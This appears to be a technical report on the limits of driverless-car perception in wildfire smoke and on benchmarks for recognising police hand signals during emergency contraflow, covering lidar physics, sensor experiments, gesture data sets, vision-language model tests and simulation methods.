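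A lidar pulse that travels 25 m and back crosses 50 m of this smoke, so about 5% of the light survives. Only 0.25% survives the round trip to 50 m. Because the light also spreads out as it travels, the return from 50 m is about one-eightieth as strong as the return from 25 m, whereas in clear air it would be a quarter as strong. A brighter laser barely helps, because doubling the power extends a 25 m range by only about 3.5 m, and car lidars already tend to work near the eye-safety limit.

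A car should be able to stop within the distance it can observe, so the range limits its speed. Suppose the useful range is 25 m, the system takes one second to react and the car brakes at 6 m/s². Its speed v must satisfy v + v²/12 = 25, which gives 12.3 m/s, or about 44 km/h (28 mph). The table lists the speeds for other visibilities, taking the useful range to be the distance at which 5% of the light survives the round trip, which is always half the visibility.

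| Visibility | Useful lidar range | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 50 m | 69 km/h |
| 50 m | 25 m | 44 km/h |
| 30 m | 15 m | 31 km/h |
| 20 m | 10 m | 23 km/h |

These speeds assume a stationary obstacle. If two cars meet head-on in a reversed lane and detect each other at 25 m, each has only 12.5 m to stop, so neither can safely exceed about 27 km/h.

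The 5% cut-off is rough, since the real limit depends on the lidar and on how well the target reflects. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping on motorways is stricter than the calculation. It requires a detection range of at least 46 m at speeds up to 60 km/h, and 150 m at 130 km/h, according to *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* (Ritter, 2025). A car with 25 m of useful range would not meet even the lowest requirement.

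### Fog chambers and a tunnel fire

*Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments* (2016), a Virginia Tech dissertation on firefighting robots, reports an early comparison of eleven sensors in smoke from real fires. The smoke ranged from dense and cool to thin and hot, and radar and thermal cameras did best at both extremes. In larger tests, a pair of thermal cameras could still measure distances in dense smoke after lidar and ordinary stereo cameras had failed.

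Car researchers have mostly tested sensors in fog, which is easier to control than smoke. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four 0.905-micrometre car lidars in a French climate chamber. A person walked away from the sensors with a panel that reflected 90% of the light hitting it, until the lidars could no longer detect the panel. When visibility was below 40 m, the lidars stopped detecting it well short of 25 m, roughly as the formula predicts. The test probably overstates the lidars' range in fog, because few things on a road reflect 90% of the light and the panel was wet from the fog, which can strengthen its reflection.

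Newer sensors still have this problem. In December 2024 tests reported by Ritter, conventional sensors degraded strongly in a 200 m Japanese fog chamber with visibility between 10 and 80 m. In one foggy scene, neither lidar nor an ordinary camera could detect pedestrians about 30 m away, but a thermal camera and a gated camera could. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which keeps most of the glare from nearby fog out of the image. Ritter recommends the gated camera, but was presenting work from the project that developed it.

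Fog results apply only partly to smoke. The droplets in the Japanese chamber were 7.5 micrometres across, several times the wavelength of either visible or lidar light, so they block both about equally. Wood smoke particles are smaller and should let lidar's longer wavelengths through somewhat better. But Bijelic and colleagues cite a small laboratory study that found no such difference between 0.6 and 1.5 micrometres in fog or smoke once visibility fell below 500 m.

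The best evidence on this point is *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023). The team burned a car tyre with petrol and diesel in an Austrian test tunnel, about 5 m in front of a colour camera, a 1.5-micrometre lidar, a thermal camera and a 77-gigahertz radar. Ten targets stood 15 to 65 m from the sensors. The lidar reached about 5 m further than the colour camera in the first burn, but failed slightly sooner than the camera in the second. The lidar was a surveying instrument that the team expected to outperform standard models in smoke, so a car's lidar might well do worse.

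How quickly the lidar's range shrinks matters as much as the range itself. In the first burn, the lidar lost all ten targets in just under three minutes, and its range fell from 37 m to 15 m in the last 48 seconds. A car travelling at a safe speed for a 37 m range would have been going much too fast 48 seconds later if it hadn't slowed down.

Smoke from a tyre fire differs from wildfire smoke. Burning rubber makes black soot, which absorbs much of the light, while smoke from grass and trees is usually paler and scatters more of it. At the same visibility, pale smoke would probably send more false echoes back to a lidar. Once a wildfire spreads to houses and cars, its smoke is a mixture of both kinds.

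### What radar and thermal cameras can still detect

The radar in the tunnel detected the targets within its range in every recording, and it picked up firefighters 26 m and 36 m away who were barely visible on the colour camera. But Ladstaedter and colleagues had limited its range to about 40 m and could not operate it while the smoke was densest.

Radar's main weakness is its coarse resolution. This radar could not separate objects less than about 3 degrees apart, which is 1.9 m at a distance of 36 m. That is enough to detect a person in the road and measure their speed, but not to tell which way an arm is pointing. Radar also cannot detect the colour of a signal or read the words on a sign, and it gets only a weak echo from a plastic cone, which may be the only thing marking the edge of a reversed lane.

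The thermal camera had an angular resolution of 0.023 degrees, or about 1.4 cm at 36 m, so it is the more promising sensor for making out an officer's gesture through smoke. People remained clearly visible in its images up to 70 m away. But the discs used to measure its range were heated to about 40°C. The unheated panels behind them were almost invisible at first because they were as cold as the tunnel. Cones, signs and lane markings can blend into a road in the same way. Flames and very hot smoke also blinded the camera for short periods.

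Because no single sensor does everything, much recent work combines them. *AF-RLIO* (2025) compared ways of tracking the position of a small wheeled robot as it drove among smoke generators outdoors. A lidar-based method without radar failed at once, with a position error of 12.8 m, more than three lane widths. A method that combined radar and lidar had an error of 0.55 m. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot learned a route by lidar on a clear day and then followed it by radar through a 20 m by 20 m area of dense chemical smoke. A driverless taxi would face a similar task if it had to match its radar readings to a map made in clear air.

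To combine the sensors well, the software has to detect when the lidar has become unreliable. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) explains that no single measurement is enough, because smoke makes returns fewer and weaker, but so do open spaces, dark surfaces and the robot's own movement. Its proposed system therefore combines several signs before it switches to radar. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) describes tests of a combined system in a tunnel with light and dense smoke. Lidar positioning got progressively worse as the smoke thickened, and the combined estimate came to depend mainly on radar.

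These results are encouraging for lane keeping, but the tests measured how well slow robots tracked their own position, not whether they could identify a person or a cone. According to the review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), one study simulated smoke by deleting lidar scans. This makes its evidence weaker, because real smoke also adds false points and is harder to handle than missing data.

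Other researchers are trying to improve lidar. In *Depth Imaging Through Smoke Using Nonparametric Estimation for Array Gm-APD LiDAR*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a lidar that can detect single photons to image a basketball and other targets about 33 to 36 m away, behind 5 m of artificial smoke. At one point the smoke covered 96% of the image and only about 1% of the light made it through the smoke and back. Their method still recovered 71% of the target, compared with about 38% for a conventional method.

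The layout made the task easier, because the smoke began almost 22 m from the lidar and its echoes arrived well before those from the targets. In the outdoor experiment in *High-Precision Depth Image Estimation for Array Gm-APD LiDAR*, the smoke canister hung about 171 m from the lidar. When a car drives through smoke, the smoke is right against the sensor, where the false echoes are strongest.

Lidar can also use a longer wavelength. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) presents a lidar that works at 3 to 3.7 micrometres. It kept a clear signal in fog that let through only one part in 100,000 of the light at 1.064 micrometres. The paper proposes using it in smoke-filled buildings, but the test chamber contained fog, so its performance in smoke is an extrapolation. Smoke particles are smaller than fog droplets, which is a physical reason to expect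 it to work in smoke too.

### When smoke looks like a wall

Smoke can also create false objects in lidar data. If the particles reflect enough light, the lidar records points in empty air, and the software may group them into an object. Dust has the same effect. In tunnel and mine tests for *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024), a dust cloud looked like a wall in the lidar data, so the planner rejected every path straight ahead and kept only those to the sides, although nothing was in the way. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) reports that in dense simulated fog, a standard detection network missed distant objects and detected nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car. On an evacuation route, a false detection like this could stop a taxi in the only open lane.

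Engineers can filter out many of the false points, for example by using the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest. Part of the pulse may bounce off the smoke while the rest continues to a solid surface, which sends back a later echo. According to *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of self-driving software on building sites, dense dust near the vehicle dominates the data when the lidar reports only the strongest echo. Ladstaedter and colleagues found that using the last echo removed most smoke points up to a certain density. In denser smoke, no light gets through, so the last echo also comes from smoke.

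Another way to filter out smoke is to delete weak returns. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) explains that smoke points tend to be weak because each particle sends little of the beam back. But smoke also weakens the returns from real objects. With 50 m visibility, only 9% of the light survives the round trip to an object 20 m away, so an officer's vest that reflects half the light looks about as bright as a nearly black surface would in clear air. A filter strict enough to remove all the smoke may therefore remove the officer too, while a looser one leaves in smoke points that the car brakes for.

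Bijelic and colleagues found the same trade-off in the sensor's settings. More laser power extended the range but could saturate the detector in clear air or light fog. A higher noise threshold suppressed clutter but also discarded real points. They suggest varying the threshold with distance, since false echoes are strongest close to the car.

The building-site software deals with this by marking weak points and keeping them while it estimates where the ground is, because that estimate becomes unstable without them. It then removes them before searching for objects. A filter could also check whether a point persists from one scan to the next, since smoke drifts and a parked car does not, but this takes time, and a car at 44 km/h covers 6 m in half a second.

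Even a good filter leaves a gap where the smoke was, and the planner should treat that gap as unknown, not as clear road. Radar can help identify what is there. If lidar shows what looks like a solid object but radar detects nothing in the same place, the object is probably smoke, although a plastic cone could produce the same readings.

### What the chambers leave out

Fog chambers are designed to give the same conditions every time, whereas conditions near a wildfire are normally uneven. Bijelic and colleagues chose not to dry their panels with heat because the warmth would have made the fog uneven. In the tunnel, the smoke rose, and the lidar could still measure the bottom of one target when the top had almost vanished. Ladstaedter and colleagues therefore advise mounting sensors low, but many driverless taxis carry their main lidar on the roof. Outdoors, wind may also push smoke down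 onto the road.

Artificial smoke is a poor substitute in other ways. *A Detection Method for Open–Close States of High-Voltage Disconnector in Smoky Environments*, a lidar test on electrical equipment, used a generator that produced particles of 5 to 10 micrometres. These are about the size of the fog droplets in the Japanese chamber and much larger than most wood-smoke particles, so a test with generated smoke may be closer to a fog test. Ladstaedter and colleagues rejected cold smoke after preliminary trials, partly because it spreads differently.

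Smoke also removes more blue light than red, which can turn the sky orange, as it did over San Francisco in September 2020. An orange cone or an amber light then stands out less in a camera image. Low sun and headlights can light up the smoke and reduce contrast further. The Japanese chamber has a powerful lamp to imitate glare, but a white lamp shining through fog does not reproduce an orange sky. Embers are bright, hot and fast-moving, so they could interfere with colour and thermal cameras, but the chamber and tunnel tests did not measure this.

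Ash can also settle on the sensors. The closest experiments use other kinds of dirt. TechWorks' *LiDAR noise factor testing* (2026) describes laboratory tests with clear and muddy water droplets on the windows of car lidars. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reports tests of a network that combines camera and lidar data, in which researchers added images of dirt to the camera data and deleted lidar points at random. Dry ash may behave differently from mud, especially if a washer jet turns it into a paste. Developers could test the effect of ash cheaply, without waiting for a fire. They can also simulate smoky scenes, but the results depend on how well the simulated smoke matches measurements like these.

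### Smoke as an operating condition

A car's operational design domain also needs to cover smoke. The 2020 BSI specification lists "smoke and pollution" as one of five kinds of airborne particulate, along with fog, dust, volcanic ash and marine particles. It gives numerical bands for rain and snow but none for smoke. It also warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, because the effect of smoke depends on the sensor's wavelength and on the size and composition of the particles.

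BSI withdrew the specification in March 2025, after it had informed an international standard, ISO 34503. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the new guide gives detailed examples for wind and rainfall but excludes test procedures. FAME's *Particulates* (2025), an entry in a European Union-funded taxonomy, still uses the old list. A developer can therefore declare heavy smoke outside its car's operating limits without stating how much smoke counts as heavy or how it tested the limit.

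The car also has to detect when it has reached the limit. The 2020 specification required an automated driving system to monitor its operating conditions, but Ritter says that no simple method of estimating visibility works well enough yet. The software lacks information about how bright the objects around it should look and where all the light is coming from. Ritter adds that by the time fog clutter appears in the lidar data, it is too late to switch the system off. A driverless car might therefore already be surrounded by smoke when it has to slow down or stop.

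An operator can avoid some of this by keeping its cars away, as Waymo does for floods. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that the company said it had suspended service because of a flash-flood warning. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports wider pauses in May 2026. Waymo does not appear to have published a similar rule for wildfire smoke.

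Air-quality readings would be a poor trigger for stopping self-driving cars. Each gram of wood smoke blocks the light crossing very roughly four square metres, so air with 250 micrograms of smoke per cubic metre is hazardous to breathe, but visibility is still about 3 km. A lidar pulse would keep about 82% of its light on a round trip to a target 100 m away. Cutting visibility to 50 m takes about 60 times as much smoke, which normally occurs only close to a fire. A city-wide threshold could therefore stop cars that can still drive well, while a taxi on a hill road might enter dense smoke before the nearest air-quality monitor detects it.

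## Recognition benchmarks: can software read an officer's hand signals?

When the air is clear enough for the cameras to pick out an officer, the software still has to interpret the officer's signals. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings labeled with the correct answers. Most published benchmarks test only whether a program can name a gesture. They leave out much of what determines whether the car should obey and where it should then drive.

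### From a figure in the road to a path

The car first has to find the person who is signalling, and most people near a road are not. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites earlier research in which pedestrians communicated explicitly in only 2.7% of road crossings.

Next, a pose network reduces the person to a stick figure, often with 17 points marking the joints and head. Most of a signal's meaning comes from the positions of the wrists and elbows, which blur, darkness and distance can easily hide.

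The software then classifies the movement. It can recognise a raised palm from a single frame, but it needs several consecutive frames to tell whether an officer is beckoning a car forward or waving it back, because both gestures pass through the same positions.

The car also has to judge whether the person has authority, which in law can depend on a badge or vest. A stick-figure representation of the person shows neither. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, count this as an advantage because the recogniser then works for any traffic controller, regardless of appearance. But it would work equally well for a neighbour with no authority to direct traffic, so the car needs a separate check on clothing and surroundings.

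Software must also work out whom a signal is for. An officer who beckons the cross traffic is also telling the self-driving car to wait, perhaps without looking at it. For *Skeleton-based traffic command recognition at road intersections for intelligent vehicles*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built a data set for this problem, with eight Chinese police gestures aimed in four directions. Their program first classifies which way the officer's body faces, then uses that to help identify the gesture. It scored 89.67% on a measure that compares the sequence of recognised commands with the correct one. Four directions are enough at a crossroads, but too few when an officer is sending two adjacent lanes different ways.

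The car then has to work out which lane the signal applies to. For traffic lights, *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) presents a benchmark with 23,904 training images. Its labels give the colour of the relevant light and whether the car may currently go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. A version for officers' hand signals would also need labels for lanes that are normally forbidden.

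A self-driving car also has to keep following an order after the gesture ends. An officer may stop a line of cars with a raised palm, then lower the arm and turn away, and the cars must still wait. Gesture benchmarks label what the officer is doing at each moment. In Wiederer and colleagues' data, a controller who glances at a watch counts as inactive, so a perfect recogniser would report no gesture even though the car still had to wait. Another part of the system has to store the order and decide when it lapses. If it drops the order too soon, for instance because a van blocks the view, the car may drive into the junction. In May 2026, a car crashed after losing sight of an officer. If the system keeps the order too long, the car blocks the road after the officer has left.

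### How small errors add up

If each of these steps succeeds 98% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that five steps all succeed is 0.98^5, or about 90%. For all seven steps, it is about 87%. To get all seven right 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.86% of the time.

Errors at different steps are seldom independent. For example, darkness that hides an officer's wrists also hides the vest. If every step failed in the same scenes, the whole chain would still succeed 98% of the time, but the failures would be concentrated in dark or smoky scenes, which are the conditions a car is most likely to meet in an emergency. A car that waits for a second wave also gets another chance to read it. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore gives a rough estimate for a single look at the officer, and a less reliable one for a whole encounter.

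A network that plans a path directly from camera images has no separate steps whose accuracies can be multiplied, but it still has to extract the same information. Bossen and colleagues doubt that such networks will learn to read gestures on their own. If an officer waves a car through a green light, no one can tell from the recording whether the driver was responding to the officer or the light.

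### Recording officers for a data set

In 2020, ordinary driving data contained almost no traffic controllers, and the rules did not allow researchers to stage gestures in real traffic. Wiederer and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University instead recorded five people in motion-capture suits directing imaginary cars in a closed space, where coloured discs marked out the junctions. Each person performed ten scenarios five times, producing 250 recordings that total 140 minutes, with every moment labelled "stop", "go", "clear" or inactive. The actors began with standard European signals and could improvise in later repetitions.

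He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published a recogniser for the eight standard Chinese police gestures. They trained and tested it on two hours of video containing 3,354 gestures. It combined a network that estimates the officer's pose with one that tracks movement over time, and ran fast enough for live video.

Some data sets are still very small. *Gesture Matters* (2026), a study of pedestrians' gestures, started with more than 1,000 videos and kept the 180 that suited its four classes. Only 28 of those show "go". The study also cut the frames before and after each gesture, but a car has to detect for itself when a gesture begins and ends.

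The Chinese benchmarks have advanced furthest. Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, used a public data set of 134,424 video frames, about two and a half hours, each labelled as one of the eight police gestures or as "no gesture". Their program used two-second windows containing only past frames, as it would in a moving car. It was right 93.3% of the time on the data set's fixed test videos.

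That figure can mislead, because a program that always answered "no gesture" would be right 56.6% of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It combines precision (the share of reported stops that were real) with recall (the share of real stops that the program found). Averaged equally over all nine classes, F1 was 91.7% for the new program and 8% for one that always answers "no gesture".

"Stop" was the weakest class, with an F1 of 85.7%. About 19% of the program's "stop" detections were wrong, and it detected no gesture in 8.5% of the windows that showed a stop. Li and colleagues had added a training penalty for mistaking "stop" for a signal to move, and they find it somewhat reassuring that most missed stops were classified as "no gesture" instead. This is little reassurance at a green light, where a car that detects no gesture will drive on.

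The program gave the correct command an average of 0.15 seconds after a gesture began. That delay excludes the time needed to decode the video, extract the pose, plan and brake. In a smaller test on three artificially darkened videos, the average F1 score was only 81%.

Li and colleagues also let the program withhold an answer when its confidence was low. Skipping the least certain tenth of the windows cut its error rate from 6.7% to 3.2%. The gain is large for a car that can slow down and check the signal again, but smaller if stopping or slowing would block the only open lane.

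### New people, new viewpoints and other countries' signals

Video frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. If researchers divide them at random between training and testing, a network can score well by remembering one person's movements. Wiederer and colleagues used stricter tests, training on four actors and testing on the fifth, or training on three viewpoints and testing on the fourth. They also tested their networks on five videos of a real person directing traffic. One of the actors appeared in those videos, so they removed that actor from the training data. The table gives the results for the network with the best F1 in the first two tests.

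| Test | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new actor | 87% | 78% |
| A new viewpoint | 87% | 77% |
| Real street video | 72% | 61% |

Scores fall when a network is tested on a person it wasn't trained on, because people differ in build, handedness and how they wave. With only four people to learn from, a network can easily mistake one person's habit for part of the signal. "Go" was generally harder to recognise than "stop", which the researchers attribute to "go" being more often a movement than a fixed pose.

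A new viewpoint is harder in a different way because it can change what a signal means. A pose that means "stop" to a driver facing the officer can mean "go" to a driver approaching from the side, so the network cannot simply learn to ignore the angle, as it could when recognizing a dog.

On the street, the software had to estimate the stick figure from camera images instead of getting it from a suit, and the results varied widely from one training run to the next. The network in the table also processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so it could use later movements that a car would not have seen yet. A simpler network that processed the recordings only forwards did slightly better on the street videos, with an F1 of 62%.

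Hand signals differ between countries, which limits how far these results carry over. The Chinese code has separate gestures for turning left and for waiting to turn left, while the German data set has only three active signals. A recogniser can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so it would label an American officer's wave as the nearest Chinese or German signal. The pose network should transfer well, but each new set of gestures needs its own labelled examples. Neither the Chinese nor the German set includes "use the oncoming lane" or "turn round and go back", the orders that matter most in improvised contraflow.

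### Asking a general model what the gesture means

One way to avoid fixed lists is to use a vision-language model, which has learned from huge collections of images and text and can answer questions about a scene in words. Bossen and colleagues tested three of these models without training them on traffic gestures. They filmed eight videos of one actor against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera, making signals such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail". They cut the videos into 62 clips of eight frames each and had each model choose among nine answers.

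The best model, VideoLLaMA3, had an F1 of 0.39. The other two scored 0.17 and 0.14, against 0.70 for descriptions written by licensed drivers. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips and "hail" for the rest, while VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" for 53. A bias towards "stop" can be unsafe in an evacuation because it leaves the car stationary when it needs to move.

The short clips made the test hard, since eight frames last barely a quarter of a second. One of the drivers described part of the "reverse" gesture as a signal to stop or slow down. The drivers also knew the whole video and its title, unlike the models. But longer clips did not obviously help the models. None of the three recognised the "reverse" gesture when given the entire video.

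Bossen and colleagues chose models small enough to run on a single graphics card without an internet connection, which excluded the strongest ones. They informally tried ChatGPT-4o on a picture of a girl walking with her arms at her sides, and it described her as raising an arm. In a car, this kind of error can be worse than missing a real signal. They also filmed 18 videos of police directing traffic at a real bicycle race, but published them without labels or scores.

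*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026), a successor, used a stronger model and separated recognising a gesture from knowing how to respond. It used 600 photographs of six hand gestures and paired each with eight settings, such as a hospital ward, a factory floor or a road with moving traffic. The model had to name the gesture and then choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down and watch, get help, do nothing, or check with a person.

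GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A lookup table that ignored the photograph and gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o the gesture in words, its score rose only to 56.2%, so misreading gestures was not the main problem. On the road with moving traffic it scored 47.7%, whereas always answering "slow down and watch" would have scored 67%.

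Human drivers might well disagree over some of these answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test any drivers. They settled the correct answers by consensus with a faculty member and two doctoral students. The settings do not specify who is gesturing, so it is debatable whether a thumbs-up beside moving traffic calls for slowing down. The 4,800 items are based on only 48 separate judgements, which gives GPT-4o's score a 95% range of 40% to 66%. The version tested dates from August 2024, and general models have improved greatly since. The result is good evidence that naming a gesture and knowing how to respond to it are different skills, but it is a poor estimate of what today's best models can do.

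*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) is motivated by a scene closer to an evacuation, in which emergency crews block a junction and a person guides cars through in contraflow. Based on pilot tests, it describes reading gestures from video alone as "not yet sufficiently reliable" for safety-critical decisions. It also treats whistles, horns and sirens as cues, which could help when smoke or a van hides the officer's arms.

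### Scoring the path instead of the gesture

The purpose of recognizing a gesture is to drive correctly, so another kind of benchmark scores the path a model proposes. Waymo's data set of rare situations, *WOD-E2E*, is the most relevant public example.

Waymo found the recordings by running automatic rules over its driving logs, using labels its software had already attached to road users and the map. It also used its sister company's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which gives the figure of 0.03%.

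The selection rules include a construction category that covers uniformed people directing traffic and route changes caused by closed roads. Other categories include emergency vehicles blocking the road and fires at the roadside, but reversed traffic and smoke do not appear in any of the rules. Even a separate score for construction would not isolate how well a model follows an officer's directions, because the category also includes closures and damaged road surfaces.

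The usual way to score a path is by its average distance from the one the human driver took. This fails when several paths are acceptable. Suppose a patrol car blocks the middle of the road and there is room to pass three metres to either side of its centre. If the human went left, a path to the right is six metres off at that point, while a path straight into the patrol car is three metres off, so the crash scores better. Timing causes the same problem, because a driver whom an officer waves forward may reasonably go at once or let a cyclist clear the junction first.

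Waymo therefore uses human ratings. For the critical moment in each recording, a prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths. Software narrows these to about a dozen, and trained raters choose three different ones, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when faults combine.

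A model's path earns the full rating of one of these three paths if it stays within set distances of that path. At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or faster, the limits are 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. They shrink at lower speeds, to half at walking pace. Outside them, the score is s × 0.1^(d − 1), where s is the rating and d is the larger of the two distance-to-limit ratios. At 11 m/s or faster, a path 1.2 m to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds scores 6.3 at that moment. The final score takes the best match among the three paths, averages the two moments and never goes below 4.

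This is much better than plain distance, and the two measures do disagree. Among 19 entries on the public leaderboard, *WOD-E2E* reports only a mild correlation between them. But the rating score has weaknesses where officers are concerned:

- A path that ignores an officer but is otherwise faultless could lose only two points for legality and still score 8, unless the rater deducts more.
- If an officer is holding a stationary car, a model that creeps forward 3 m in five seconds can still get full marks, because the limit at that speed is 3.6 m.
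- The model receives a route command of left, right or straight on, which Waymo derives from where the recorded car went next. If an officer diverted the car to the left, the command gives the answer away.

Averaging scores also hides failures. If 1% of the test scenes involved an officer, and a model's score fell from 10 to 4 in every one, its overall score would drop by 0.06. The published entries that *WOD-E2E* describes score from 7.54 to 7.99.

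Waymo's baseline model could hardly have recognized a wave, because it receives only the current camera images, with no earlier frames, and all eight views share a single picture of 768 by 768 pixels. The benchmark also doesn't let a model's path affect what happens next, so an officer cannot respond to a missed signal by repeating it.

### Can a general model reason its way through?

The case for general models is that their training data includes something about nearly everything in the scene. A model trained on traffic codes, news photographs and accounts of evacuations could infer from the vest, the patrol car, the cones and the line of cars on the wrong side of the road that the police have reversed the lane, even without a training example of that exact scene. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) reviews driving systems built on this idea, including one for rare situations that describes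 the scene, analyses it and then plans.

The leaderboard results offer some support for this. Poutine, which writes out its reasoning before it proposes a path, has the highest score described in *WOD-E2E*, 7.99. Its developers also trained it to maximise the rating score itself, so part of its lead may come from that training. Two other reasoning models scored 7.74 and 7.56, both below a conventional planner at 7.78.

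When an officer overrides a red light, traffic rules conflict, and general models have struggled with such conflicts. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests models on five levels, from single traffic rules to conflicting ones, and reports that models that do well on simple tasks often fail on complex ones. Extra training on such cases improved performance substantially. *DriveQA* (2025) likewise found that models grasped basic traffic concepts but had limited ability to apply them in driving scenarios.

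A model that writes out its reasoning may respond too slowly. To use invented figures, a model that writes 100 words at 50 words a second takes two seconds. At 44 km/h the car covers 24 m in that time, which is about the useful range of lidar when visibility is 50 m. Developers can reduce the problem by pairing a slow model with a fast one. *MindDriver* (2026) describes an earlier system, DriveVLM, in which a language model proposes a rough path and a second model refines it. Cars also tend to approach an officer slowly, so a delay of a second or two matters mainly when the officer suddenly orders a halt.

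Inconsistency is harder to fix. Kim and colleagues found that across 100 photographs of the same gesture in the same setting, GPT-4o gave its most common response about 90% of the time on average. Another model was nearly as consistent, but mainly because it answered "stop at once" to 62% of the items.

A driving model that explains a situation correctly must also move the car correctly. *MindDriver* describes matching reasoning to precise action as an unsolved problem, and *RedLight-VLA* (2026) illustrates it with ordinary traffic lights. In a curated test, a vision-language driving model overshot the stop line at 7.3% of red lights. Training it to attend to the light and the line cut this to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Officers are much rarer in training data than red lights, so this trade-off is likely to be worse when a model responds to officers' signals.

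The most serious objection is that a model may confidently misread the officer. Remote assistance helps only if the software asks for it, and a fluent explanation doesn't show that the model is right. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, "check with a person" was the correct response to a quarter of the items, but three of the five models never chose it and a fourth chose it 16 times in 4,800. GPT-4o chose it at about the right rate, but often for the wrong items.

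A developer could require a general model and a separate gesture recogniser to agree before the car enters an oncoming lane, and have the car request help when they differ. This would prevent some wrong-way driving, but more cars would stop. It would not catch a mistake that both models make, which is most likely when smoke or darkness has degraded the images they both use.

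## Simulation and staged tests: building the emergency instead of waiting for it

Recorded images cannot show what happens after a car misreads an officer's wave. A real officer would wave again, shout or walk over, and the car could respond again. To test that exchange, developers can simulate the scene, with an officer and other traffic that react to the car, or stage it with real people on a closed road. Both methods let them create as many contraflow encounters as they are willing to pay for. But someone has to decide what the emergency looks like, and a car may pass only because the invented scene was easier than a real one.

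### Replaying a recorded drive

The simplest kind of simulation is log replay, in which engineers run new software on the sensor data from an earlier drive to see what it would have done. Waymo has long used simulations based on recorded drives to judge whether its test drivers were right to take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists the company's real collisions and every contact that simulation predicted would have happened without the driver's intervention. Waymo also runs new software on large amounts of past driving. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that this covers far more miles than test cars could drive with the new version. It can also reveal situations that the old version handled correctly but the new one mishandles.

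A recording has the great advantage of showing real officers, cones and smoke, but it fits only as long as the new software drives as the old software did. Suppose the recorded car set off at 5 m/s as soon as an officer waved, and the new software waits two seconds longer. The simulated car is then 10 m behind the recorded one, and the simulator has to reconstruct what the car's cameras would see from there. The officer's behaviour is harder to correct. The recorded officer saw the car leave and turned to the next one, so in the replay the officer ignores a car that is still waiting.

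Engineers can also alter details of a recording. Waymo changes the positions or speeds of other road users to make a collision more likely, so its test drivers can keep a safe distance while they collect the data. A similar change could test how a car responds when its map doesn't match the road. If engineers reverse the stored direction of the car's lane in an ordinary recording, the map will show the car and everyone around it driving the wrong way. A car that brakes hard or tries to leave the lane is relying too much on its map. This test needs no footage of contraflow, but it leaves out the officer directing traffic and the signs that drivers would see from behind.

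Alterations like these cannot make a replay very different from situations the fleet has already encountered. According to a Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews (2026), traditional simulators are limited by the road data that companies collect.

### Scenes with adjustable parameters

Engineers can instead write a scene from scratch, usually in increasing detail. They might begin with a plain description, such as "an officer waves the car into the oncoming lane". They then set ranges, such as an approach speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a distance to the officer of 10 to 60 m. From these they choose exact values, such as 30 km/h and 25 m, so anyone can repeat the test.

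The number of possible tests grows quickly as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, a problem engineers call parameter explosion. Waymo deals with it by choosing representative cases. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for example, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes or five. Engineers know much less about which details matter in contraflow. An officer's dust mask, for instance, may or may not confuse the detector.

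Developers can also choose the next scenes based on the car's earlier failures. Kusano and colleagues accept that this is useful for finding unexpected faults, but point out that each software release is then tested on different scenes, which makes releases hard to compare. A developer can reasonably use both a guided search to find faults and a fixed set of scenes to measure progress.

Written scenes can also help locate the cause of a failure. A simulator can bypass the sensors and give the planner the officer's order directly. If the car still freezes, the fault lies in the planner or the map. If it drives correctly when given the order but freezes when it relies on simulated camera images, it is missing or misreading the officer. But a test that always bypasses the sensors is not evidence that the car will obey a real officer, and Kusano and colleagues consider realistic sensor data essential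 for judging the whole system.

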